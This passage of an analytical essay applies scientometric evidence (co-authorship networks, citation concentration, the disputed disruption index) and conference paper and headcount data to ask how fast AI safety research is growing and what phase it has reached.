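Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern on more fields, without relying on experts to choose the papers. They took about 189,000 articles on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, posted on an open preprint server between 1992 and 2015. They sorted the articles into 50 topics using a topic model, which groups documents by the words they share. The model had no information about authors. They then built a co-authorship network for each topic, month by month.

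In 22 topics, separate groups first joined into a loose, treelike network that later became dense, and the average distance between authors rose and then fell. Another 17 topics reached only the treelike stage. The remaining 11 formed no giant component, according to the paper's full table, though its text gives the number as nine. Citron and Way found a very different pattern in articles picked at random, so not every large set of papers develops the way the topics did.

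Some topics appeared to lack a giant component because data were missing. On the preprint server, research on the mechanical properties of materials had 525 articles and no giant component. In a second database, Web of Science, Citron and Way found 2,345 articles and a dense giant component. Ten topics, mostly experimental, changed this way. In all, 32 of the 50 topics became dense in at least one database.

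These results confirm that forming a giant component is common in established areas of physics, not that it is universal, and the finding does not depend on picking out famous successes. Citron and Way did not test the densification exponent or the claim that every field goes through the transition in the same way. They point out that a field can be well established without a dense network if its groups seldom collaborate with each other. A missing giant component is therefore weak evidence that a field is immature.

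They also questioned the assumption that links are permanent. A network with permanent links can hardly break up, even if everyone in the field has stopped working together. When they let a link expire unless the two authors published together again within a set time, some giant components formed much more slowly or not at all. The quantum computing network held together with a limit of five years. In the topic they label the Mott-Hubbard model, a theory of how electrons interact in solids, the giant component began to break up with a limit of two or five years.

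### Connected fields and productive fields

The nine fields in the 2015 paper had all grown large enough to attract a historian's attention. If hundreds of small fields had also formed giant components and then disappeared, this sample would not include them. Forecasting from a giant component would require knowing how often fields that have one go on to do well, which neither study reports.

Longer author lists can also look like densification. Suppose the first 100 people in a field write papers in pairs, the next 900 write in groups of three, and nobody belongs to more than one group. The number of links rises from 50 to 950 while the number of authors rises tenfold. That gives an exponent of about 1.28, close to the figure for sustainability science, even though no group has more than three people. A giant component is harder to produce this way, but very long author lists can distort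 it too. One company report with 100 authors creates 4,950 links and puts all 100 people in the same component, even if some of them have never spoken.

A connected network can exist without a shared set of ideas. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that large collections such as US patents go through similar transitions, although they cover many unrelated fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser therefore consider the transition necessary for a successful field but probably not sufficient. The results for condensed matter suggest it may not even be necessary. None of these studies measured whether the research became more valuable after the network joined up, which is what matters for a returns curve.

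If the interpretation is right, a giant component shows that people have enough in common to collaborate across groups, which removes one cause of low returns in the pre-threshold phase. It is little help in locating the inflection point, because it can form early in a field's growth. Cosmic strings research had a tenth of its eventual authors when its giant component formed, and nanotechnology had less than half a percent. The network also wouldn't show a decline in returns, because its links are permanent and keep it connected. Signs of saturation are easier to look for in citations.

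### Running the test on alignment research

AI safety is not among the nine fields or the 50 topics, so these studies leave open whether alignment researchers have formed a giant component, and when. The calculation itself is fairly simple:

1. Collect the papers, using both a narrow and a broad definition of alignment research, and have people in the field check the lists. Alignment researchers have published a good deal on forums and company websites, and leaving this out could hide a giant component, as it did for experimental physics.
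2. Identify the authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser used a surname and first initial in their 2008 report, which can merge different people and create false connections between groups. Full names have the opposite fault of splitting one person into several.
3. For each year, count everyone who has published so far and every pair who have published together. The slope of the logarithm of links against the logarithm of authors is the densification exponent.
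4. For each year, compute the share of authors in the largest component, the average distance between them, and the measure of the other groups' sizes. A transition would appear as a peak in the last of these and a rapid rise in the share, and later as a fall in the average distance.
5. Repeat the calculation with links that expire after two, five and ten years, and again without the papers that have the longest author lists.
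6. Compare the results with equally large random samples of machine learning papers.

The comparison with random samples is particularly important for alignment because many alignment authors also work in machine learning, where people collaborate widely. Some of the links between them may come from that wider community rather than from ideas specific to alignment. If alignment papers formed a much larger component than random samples did, and that component remained connected after old links expired, that would be good evidence of a coherent field.

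The test is also worth running on each subagenda, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). Bettencourt and Kaiser found that carbon nanotube research, a part of nanotechnology, went through its own transition with far fewer authors. Interpretability researchers could likewise have formed a connected community before alignment researchers as a whole did, and a single network for the whole field might not show it.

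## How citations change when a field grows large

Citations show which earlier papers researchers still rely on and whether newer ones replace them. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how citation patterns change as a field grows. They analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics, and measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year. They found that in large fields, a few papers stay at the top of the citation rankings and new ones rarely join them.

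### Central papers in small and large fields

Their first measure is inequality in citations, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It would be zero if every paper received the same number of citations and close to one if a single paper received them all. It reaches about 0.5 in the largest fields. Electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject in the data, shows how citation shares changed as one field grew.

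| Papers published a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The second measure is how closely the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers matches the next year's ranking, which Chu and Evans calculated as a correlation. A correlation of one means the order stayed the same, and zero means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1 percent of papers received as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just below them received about 17 percent fewer each year, a rate that would halve their yearly citations in under four years.

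Chu and Evans also found that the more papers a field published in a year, the smaller the share of them that ever became one of the field's top 0.1 percent most cited. The papers that did get there rose faster in larger fields. For papers from 1980, a regression across all subjects gives a median climb of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. One would expect a slow climb if researchers find a paper in the reference lists of other papers and then cite it themselves. A paper that reaches the top within a year must have become known some other way.

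Some of the stability may arise because larger citation counts vary less in percentage terms. If citations arrive at random around a steady average, a paper that averages 10 a year will typically vary by about 3, or 30 percent, while one that averages 1,000 will vary by about 32, or 3 percent. The leading papers of a small field will therefore swap places more often, even if researchers' opinions of them never change. The top 50 papers are also a smaller share of a large field. A low correlation in a field as small as AI safety would therefore be weak evidence that its central ideas were still changing.

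### How too many papers could slow a field

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is overload. Reviewers and readers who cannot keep up with new papers stop judging each one on its merits and instead classify it by its relation to work they already know. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of famous papers, and an idea that does not fit any famous paper is less likely to be published, read or cited.

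The second mechanism is competition between new ideas, which they compare to grains falling on a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a new idea may need a period of attention to spread through a field, and in a large field the next idea arrives before it has spread.

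Overload would be a different cause of saturation from the usual one, in which researchers have already solved the easy problems. Good problems would remain, but each new paper would make other papers harder to notice. A funder could respond by paying for reviews, or for fewer and more thorough papers, instead of moving money to another field. Chu and Evans make similar suggestions, including a clearer hierarchy of journals and promotion rules that ignore how many papers a person has written.

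The evidence for overload is indirect, because it comes from data on what researchers cite, not what they read. The most relevant result comes from tracking individual authors in electrical engineering over time. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1 percent. So experienced researchers did change their habits, as the overload theory predicts. But the share of all citations going to those papers rose by about 8 points as the field grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, so the 2-point change would explain only part of the rise.

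### Size or age

Large fields are usually older than small ones, and age alone could produce a stable set of central papers. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe how researchers in a new field might try several lines of work until they settle on a fruitful one, which becomes a shared foundation and helps the field grow. They say their analysis cannot directly rule this out, but they doubt that one early foundation could serve a field well for many decades.

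In a regression that adjusted for calendar year and fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without these adjustments, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.74 over two tenfold increases, or nearly 0.25 for each. Well over half of the raw relationship therefore seems to come from the age of fields or from other differences between them. The remainder could still have a cause other than size, because some fields mature faster than others, and a field that finds a good method early may grow and develop stable rankings at the same time.

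Researchers' age may also matter. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* (2026) reports a study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and co-authors, which found that the paper a scientist cited most often usually dated from early in their career. After the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994, American scholars began to cite older papers relative to their British colleagues, who still had to retire at 65. A field with many senior members could therefore keep citing the same papers even if newcomers had plenty of good problems to work on.

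### The disruption index

Chu and Evans's last two findings rely on the disruption index, also called the CD index, which many researchers use to judge whether a paper replaced earlier work or added to it. The index compares later papers that cite the paper but not its references with those that cite both.

Suppose paper B has one reference, an older paper A. Papers C, D and E appear later, and each cites A, B or both. The score of B is

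(papers citing only B − papers citing both) / (papers citing A, B or both)

| What the later papers cite | Calculation | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| C and D cite only B, E cites only A | (2 − 0) / 3 | 0.67 |
| C cites only B, D cites both, E cites only A | (1 − 1) / 3 | 0 |
| C and D cite both, E cites only A | (0 − 2) / 3 | −0.67 |

When people who use B no longer mention A, this suggests that B has replaced A. When they cite both, they treat B as an addition to A. Scores range from −1 to 1, and most studies count only citations from the first five years after publication.

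Chu and Evans found that 49 percent of new papers had a positive disruption score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27 percent in fields with 10,000 and 13 percent in fields with 100,000. The share of new papers with scores in the top 5 percent overall fell from 8.8 percent in the small fields to 0.6 percent in the largest.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the same thing had happened across science. As Curry and Waltman (2026) summarize the result in *Disruption eruption*, the average score fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero, in a range of disciplines. Park, Leahey and Funk thought changes in citation practices were unlikely to explain the trend, according to *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023).

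### Missing references and longer reference lists

Missing references can inflate a paper's score on the index. If a database lost B's reference to A in the last row of the table, C and D would appear to cite only B, and E would drop out of the count. B's score would rise from −0.67 to 2/2, or 1, the highest possible. Any paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as another paper cites it.

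If old papers are more likely to be missing their references in the data, this error alone will make the average score fall over time. For example, suppose papers with missing references score 1 and all others score 0. If 10 percent of papers from an early year are missing their references, against 2 percent from a later year, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this accounts for most of the reported decline. In the data Park's team used, 972,161 papers, about 4 percent of the total, had a score of exactly 1. A software bug left these papers out of the charts of score distributions but not the yearly averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked the original documents of 100 papers that another database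 listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' database had faults of its own. A fifth of the sample they could check was not research, including editorials, obituaries and children's books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had inspected, 48 were also in the database used for the 2023 study, which had recorded the references of 45 correctly. Park and colleagues then applied the critics' own regression to their original data, with an adjustment for papers without references. Predicted scores still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate.

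This reply shows that missing references probably don't explain the whole decline, but it doesn't show that research became less disruptive. Reference lists have also grown longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. If B also cited a famous paper that 97 other papers cite, the denominator would rise from 3 to 100 and the score would move from −0.67 to −0.02. Longer lists therefore push scores towards zero however disruptive the research is. After adjusting for this and other problems, Petersen and colleagues found a slight increase in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015.

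*Nature* published a revised version of the critique and a new reply in August 2026. Vincent Ginis, who led the critical study, said in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, but that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 studies that found a decline, some of which used no citation data. In October, Curry still considered the dispute unresolved, though he saw signs of a compromise (*Meta Morsels 3*, 2026). One obstacle is that outsiders cannot repeat the original analysis exactly, because Park's team could not share its database.

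Chu and Evans took their disruption scores from an earlier study, so their last two findings share some of these problems. Counting only whether a score is positive avoids the effect of a larger denominator, but a missing reference can still turn a negative score into a positive one. A longer reference list also gives later authors more chances to cite both the paper and one of its references. The results on inequality and on the top 50 don't use the index and are more reliable.

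Even a correct disruption score can be hard to interpret. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarizes a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore each other. Progress in those subjects is cumulative, so a low score need not mean stagnation. Park and colleagues mention studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. If alignment papers also had high scores, the cause could be new ideas or researchers not having read each other's work.

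### Saturation or consolidation

A field's central papers may stay the same for two reasons, which belong to different phases of the returns curve. Researchers may be unable or unwilling to move beyond old ideas, so each new paper adds little. Or they may have found methods that work, so newcomers can build on them and achieve more than the founders could. This second pattern, consolidation, is common in the accelerating phase and fits Chu and Evans's own account of a young field settling on a fruitful line of work.

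The most-cited papers offer a clue to why citation patterns change as a field grows. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) notes that the most-cited paper in all of science, from 1951, introduced a way to measure protein. People cite it because they use the method, so more scientists means more citations. According to the editorial, this probably doesn't explain the pattern in physics, since the most-cited articles in one leading applied physics journal are not methods papers. One of them helped its author win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But later researchers can also use a discovery, so this example doesn't rule out consolidation.

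Reading a sample of the citing papers would be more informative than classifying the cited ones. If most citing authors use the central papers' methods or test their claims, the field is probably consolidating. If most only mention the central papers in the introduction and do work that doesn't depend on them, the citations are closer to what Chu and Evans call "intellectual badges", which authors use to show reviewers where a paper belongs.

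A second test is whether the field produces new branches. *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (Chavalarias and Cointet, 2013) reconstructs the histories of scientific fields from large digital libraries. It outlines a typical life cycle in which fields become more cohesive after they emerge and later renew their ideas by splitting or merging. A field could therefore keep the same 50 central papers while its subfields develop new ones. Chu and Evans acknowledge that progress may now occur within subfields, which their subject categories are too broad to capture. For AI safety, it would make sense to rank the most-cited papers separately for each subagenda.

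The overload theory needs its own test. Specialists could rate new papers without knowing their authors or citation counts, and researchers could compare those ratings with the citations the papers later receive. If overload is the problem, highly rated papers should go unnoticed more often in large fields than in small ones. For alignment, the relevant size may be that of machine learning as a whole, because many alignment researchers have to follow both literatures and could be overloaded long before their own field is large.

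None of these tests measures returns directly, so the most useful addition would be a record of how much effort each substantial result takes. If that effort falls while the central papers stay the same, the field is very likely consolidating. If it rises while researchers keep producing variations on the same few papers, saturation is the better explanation.

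## Counts of AI safety papers and citations

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large conferences, so the lists of accepted papers give the clearest yearly count of AI safety research.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The AI safety class covers research on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the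 total.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Share divided by previous year's | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
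| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The last row, for 2026, is incomplete because the classification does not yet include papers from NeurIPS (2026), which will meet in December. Its reviewers have already chosen the papers, and Mila (2026), a research institute in Montreal, has announced more than 90 acceptances. The 999 papers of 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with the 744 of 2025.

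Comparing only ICLR and ICML roughly corrects for the conference missing from the 2026 count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, counts 7,033 papers at the two conferences in 2025. About 430 of them were probably on safety, since all three conferences have similar shares of safety papers. The same two conferences had 999 safety papers in 2026, about 2.3 times as many. The count for all three conferences had doubled the previous year, so growth in the number of safety papers shows no sign of slowing.

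The classification leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where a large part of safety research appears. It also counts every paper equally, however much or little the paper reduces the risk of a disaster. The early counts are less reliable than the later ones. If the model had wrongly labelled 0.3 percent of non-safety papers as safety, those errors would make up about 8 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only about 33 of the 999 in 2026. The rise since 2023 is therefore much more certain than the 25-fold rise in the share since 2019.

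Silva made a similar count at ten conferences, including these three. One language model screened 69,290 papers, and another reread the candidates and dropped those in which safety was only a side issue. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent) to 160 in 2023 (1.5 percent), 580 in 2024 (4.0 percent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). These shares are very close to those in the table, but the two counts are not independent, because the three shared conferences supply 59 percent of the papers in Silva's data and both classifications use DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes.

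Silva checked the labels against those of a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research, and for 85 percent on whether safety or ethics was a central concern. A human reader then reviewed 30 disagreements from the first screening and found the study's model wrong in 18, each time for keeping a paper it should have dropped. The first screening therefore tends to count too many papers, which is why the second reading is needed.

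### Slowing or steady growth

The share of safety papers at the three conferences was 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.2 percent in 2024, 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026. Each year's share was 2.7, 1.5 and then 1.4 times the previous year's, which could suggest that growth is slowing, but the gains in percentage points were 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3, which could be called steady. Both descriptions fit because a steady gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total. If the share kept rising by two points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.24 in 2027 and 1.19 in 2028.

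The ratio of 2.7 could not have lasted, because it would have taken the share past 80 percent by 2027 and past 100 percent a year later. The ratio for any rapidly growing share has to fall eventually, so a falling ratio is weak evidence that researchers are running out of good problems.

A count of 744 papers could easily have been 30 higher or lower by chance, so the fall from 1.5 to 1.4 means very little. The differences between the three yearly gains could also be due to chance. The case for slowing therefore depends almost entirely on 2024, when the share nearly tripled. Silva's figures fit steady growth slightly better, with gains of 2.5 points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025.

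In absolute numbers rather than shares, there were 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, and 374 more in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone probably added about 570. Growth appears to be accelerating, though partly because the conferences accepted many more papers overall.

Silva calls the change between 2023 and 2024 an inflection, meaning the start of rapid growth. An inflection point on an S-shaped returns curve is nearly the opposite, because it marks where returns start to diminish.

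### A count a hundred times larger

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, looks for safety research among all kinds of English-language AI articles. It found 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. ETO says these are 21 percent of all safety articles it found, which implies a total of about 56,000. As a check, ETO's table of highly cited safety articles includes 1,643 American ones, or 30 percent, which implies about 5,500 highly cited articles in all. If these are the most cited tenth of safety articles, as in earlier editions, the full total is about 55,000.

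The three-conference classification has 585 safety papers for the same six years, about a hundredth as many. Its yearly count rose from 9 to 370 over that time, while American output in ETO's data grew 66 percent, or about 11 percent a year.

ETO also counted papers from outside the United States, where growth was faster, at 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported worldwide growth of 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, or about 33 percent a year. But safety's share of AI research was about 2 percent in both that edition and the one before it, so by ETO's definition safety research roughly kept pace with AI research as a whole. In the conference data, safety's share rose from 0.3 to 4.2 percent between 2019 and 2024. Only the conference data clearly meet Rotolo and colleagues' criterion that an emerging field should grow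 faster than its parent field.

ETO's American figures also change oddly between editions. The earlier edition has about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, 30 percent of them, or about 13,500, with American authors. The later edition, which covers 2019–2024, has only 11,829 articles with American authors. The number should have risen if American output was growing, so ETO probably revised its data or its information on where authors work. The 66 percent is therefore best taken as a rough estimate, and comparing editions can't show a trend in American research.

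### What counts as safety research

ETO says its definition is deliberately broad. It covers research to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Examples include explaining a model's decisions, removing unwanted bias, and keeping a model accurate when its input is noisy or differs from its training data. An article on making a medical image classifier work on scans from an unfamiliar hospital could qualify, even if it doesn't address the risk of powerful AI escaping human control.

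Staff at ETO's parent organisation labelled articles by hand, and the team then labelled many more using simple rules based on keywords or clues such as the year of publication. It kept rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time and trained a classifier on the results. If the classifier learned to treat a recent date as a sign of safety research, part of the measured growth comes from the method. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

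A broad definition makes growth look slower because the count starts from a large base of older research. ETO's total averages about 9,400 articles a year. Even if that total included all 370 safety papers from the 2024 conferences, they would be 4 percent of an average year, so a 41-fold rise to 370 would hardly change it.

A narrow definition can exaggerate growth in another way. Silva's rules count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research, but an attack on a large language model as safety research. Researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models could therefore enter the safety count while asking the same kind of question. The safety category also covers only highly capable systems, and there were few of those to study in 2019, so it was bound to start with almost no papers.

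Two reasonable definitions of AI safety research can classify papers from the same conferences very differently. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers at twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches. Silva found that 1,882 of the papers they classed as safety were also in the ten-conference data. Silva's first screening classed only 27 percent of these as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The two studies agreed far more about which papers were on ethics.

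Some definitions of AI safety research depend on the author's motives. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list from 2020, covered research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers called the papers of Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, borderline because they would probably exist even if nobody had that motive. This test excludes most of the work that ETO includes.

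Safety's share of papers also depends heavily on which field is counted, and it is much larger in generative AI research than in AI research in general. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looks only at generative AI, which produces text or images. Between January 2020 and March 2025, research on safety and reliability made up about 14 percent of the academic papers it covers and 20 percent of the corporate ones, after an adjustment for shared authorship.

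### What earlier counts showed

In *AI safety* (2020), one of the first attempts to measure the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019, using terms such as "adversarial examples" and "AI safety". They refined their searches until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. They found a significant increase in publications since 2015, with research on explaining AI decisions contributing most. They warned that their search terms could miss papers or catch irrelevant ones, and that the growing number of places to publish might have raised the counts.

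In early 2020, that study gave reasonable grounds to think that the field had been accelerating for several years. The conference data, with nine safety papers in 2019 and only 26, 31 and 48 in the next three years, would probably have suggested that it had hardly started. Many of the study's papers came from journals such as *Expert Systems with Applications*, which a count of machine learning conferences excludes.

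Counts based on careful reading can still miss much of the research. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found 2,666 papers by searching two databases in November 2023 and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading through these, they kept 383, leaving out papers that showed no clear concern for safety or applied to only one narrow use. The yearly number of papers had risen since 2016. But they included mainly peer-reviewed papers, and they acknowledge that this misses much of the research that companies publish themselves or that people discuss on forums.

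The number of AI safety papers at conferences can rise without any increase in research, for example if researchers who used to post their results on a forum begin submitting them to ICLR. Growth in conference papers is good evidence that mainstream machine learning has accepted safety as a topic, but it does not by itself show that safety research has grown.

### Citations per paper

Citations seem to measure quality as well as quantity. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety articles from 2017–2022 averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The next edition, covering 2018–2023, reports averages of 28 for safety and 16 for AI in general.

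Rapid growth in the number of papers can by itself lower the average number of citations, so the fall from 33 to 28 is not necessarily a sign of saturation. Suppose every paper receives five citations a year, and we count citations for papers that are one to six years old. If the field publishes the same number of papers each year, the average is 17.5 citations. If it doubles its output each year, the average is only about 9.5 because most of its papers are very young, although each one still receives five citations a year. ETO noted an especially large rise in safety articles in 2023, and those articles had had little time to collect citations. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) likewise suggests that papers published after 2020 may not have had enough time to be fully cited.

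Popular topics distort the figures in the opposite direction, because papers on a fast-growing topic receive more citations even if they are no more useful. For example, each new paper on a topic might cite ten older papers on the same topic. If the number of new papers doubles every year, each year produces about as many papers as all previous years combined, so an older paper gains about ten citations a year on average. If the number grows by 10 percent a year, there are about ten older papers for every new one, so each older paper gains only about one.

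Growth in the number of papers that could cite safety work could explain much of safety's lead over AI research in general. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth in both papers and citations. The number of papers on other topics has also grown. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that five large AI conferences added more papers in a single year between 2023 and 2025 than they published in all of 2017. ICLR alone grew roughly nineteenfold between 2017 and 2025. A safety paper can therefore collect more citations than an equally good one from 2017 because more people are writing papers.

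A few articles also heavily influence the averages. American safety articles in ETO's latest data average 48.1 citations. The highly cited ones, 14 percent of the total, average 235.3 and account for 68 percent of the citations, while the rest average about 18. One very successful paper can greatly raise a country's or a university's average, even if the rest of the country's or university's work has not changed.

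Comparing papers only with others from the same year and on the same topic would remove some of these distortions. ETO's earlier editions chose the top tenth of papers separately for each publication year, which adjusts for age but not for topic. Even with both adjustments, a high rank would show that researchers had noticed a paper, not that it had made AI systems safer.

### Paper growth in each phase

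The number of papers in the conference series grew little until 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. The same rise could happen in any of the three phases, so it doesn't establish which one the field is in. The series does resemble what one might expect from the first two phases, with few papers in the pre-threshold phase and larger increases each year in the accelerating phase. In the saturating phase, one might expect the count to level off.

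Take the increase from 370 papers in 2024 to 744 in 2025. The causes in each of these cases are invented:

- In the pre-threshold phase, twice as many people might write safety papers, mostly about methods that don't work yet. The count doubles, but the missing tools and concepts are still missing.
- In the accelerating phase, the number of authors might grow by half while better tools and supervision let each of them publish a third more. Total output again doubles, and this time each person achieves more.
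- In the saturating phase, three times as many authors might each publish a third less, because the remaining problems are harder. Or each might publish as much as before by making small changes to standard experiments, so that the count keeps up with the number of authors while the value of each paper falls.

A flat count would be just as ambiguous. Conferences could stop expanding, or researchers could write fewer, more thorough papers or keep their results private. Juric and colleagues mention that the research institute MIRI had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing at least how many people were doing the research and how experienced they were.

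## Counts of AI safety researchers and their path to independence

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety comes from one person's lists of organisations, made in 2022 and September 2025. The compiler used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and recent research to guess how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on safety at each organisation, counting two half-time researchers as one FTE.

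| Type of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Yearly growth between the two totals | Yearly growth fitted to the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |

Non-technical work means policy, governance and advocacy. The fitted rates come from curves covering 2010 to 2025, so they may not exactly match growth over the last three years. But much of the difference comes from how the compiler reconstructed the past.

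### Projecting organisations back in time

The compiler knew when each organisation was founded and roughly how large it was in 2025, but not its size in between. The 2025 version assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. For example, it lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety FTEs both in 2025 and in 2010, the year it was founded.

Applying each organisation's 2025 headcount to every year since its founding understates growth, because it captures the founding of new organisations but misses all growth inside existing ones. Suppose one organisation started with 2 people in 2016 and another with 2 people in 2021, and each has 20 people in 2025. The true total rose from 2 to 40, or 39 percent a year. The method gives 20 people in 2016 and 40 in 2025, or 8 percent a year.

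On the real list, organisations that existed by 2022 account for about 400 technical and 290 non-technical FTEs, which the method treats as the totals for 2022. The compiler's estimates in 2022 were 300 and 100. With the higher starting figures, growth to 2025 works out to only about 15 percent a year for technical work and 18 percent for non-technical work. The 2022 edition instead assumed that organisations grew steadily from nothing, and its fitted rate for technical researchers was 28 percent.

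Comparing the two published totals has a different problem. The 2022 edition counted non-technical researchers, while the 2025 edition also includes campaigners such as Pause AI (20 FTEs) and regulators such as the European AI Office (50 FTEs). Much of the 71 percent therefore comes from the wider definition. For technical work, the true rate since 2022 is plausibly between 15 and 26 percent, although it could be higher if the lists miss fast-growing groups.

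Readers of the 2025 edition noticed that figures for past years keep going up. The 2022 edition counted fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 edition counted more than 100. One reader suggested the compiler keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, in which case the true current total might be 1.5 to 2 times the published one. The compiler replied that the new assumption about past sizes explains part of the revision. Another reader, who was around in 2015, thought the new figure of about 50 for that year was too high and guessed 30 at most. The compiler agreed. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence of a present undercount than they appear.

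There are other reasons to expect an undercount. An employee of one Berkeley research centre put its technical staff at 18, where the list had 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Some errors inflate the count. One version listed the same organisation twice, and a researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 FTEs on the list thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

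One reader thought the curves looked S-shaped because they flattened in 2025, but the compiler replied that the year was only three-quarters over. A list of organisations will nearly always flatten at its recent end, because new groups take time to become visible. Reading that flattening as a sign of an S-curve is the same mistake as placing an inflection at about the present, except that it is caused by late data rather than by the fitted curve.

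Head counts also conflict with paper counts on whether safety is growing faster than the rest of AI. A reader estimated, partly from company staff numbers, that AI capabilities research grows 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than any of the growth rates above for technical safety researchers. Yet safety's share of conference papers rose sixfold between 2022 and 2025, and the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold while technical safety FTEs doubled. People outside the listed organisations probably wrote many of those papers.

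### What independence means

A head count gives equal weight to someone who sets a research agenda and someone who needs daily instructions. The 2022 estimate came with a forecast that the number of papers and posts would grow in proportion to the number of researchers. The compiler based this on Lotka's law, a formula for how many authors in a field publish one article, two articles and so on. Doubling the number of authors in the formula doubles total output, but only because it assumes the mix of productive and unproductive people stays the same. That mix will change if a field grows mainly by taking on beginners.

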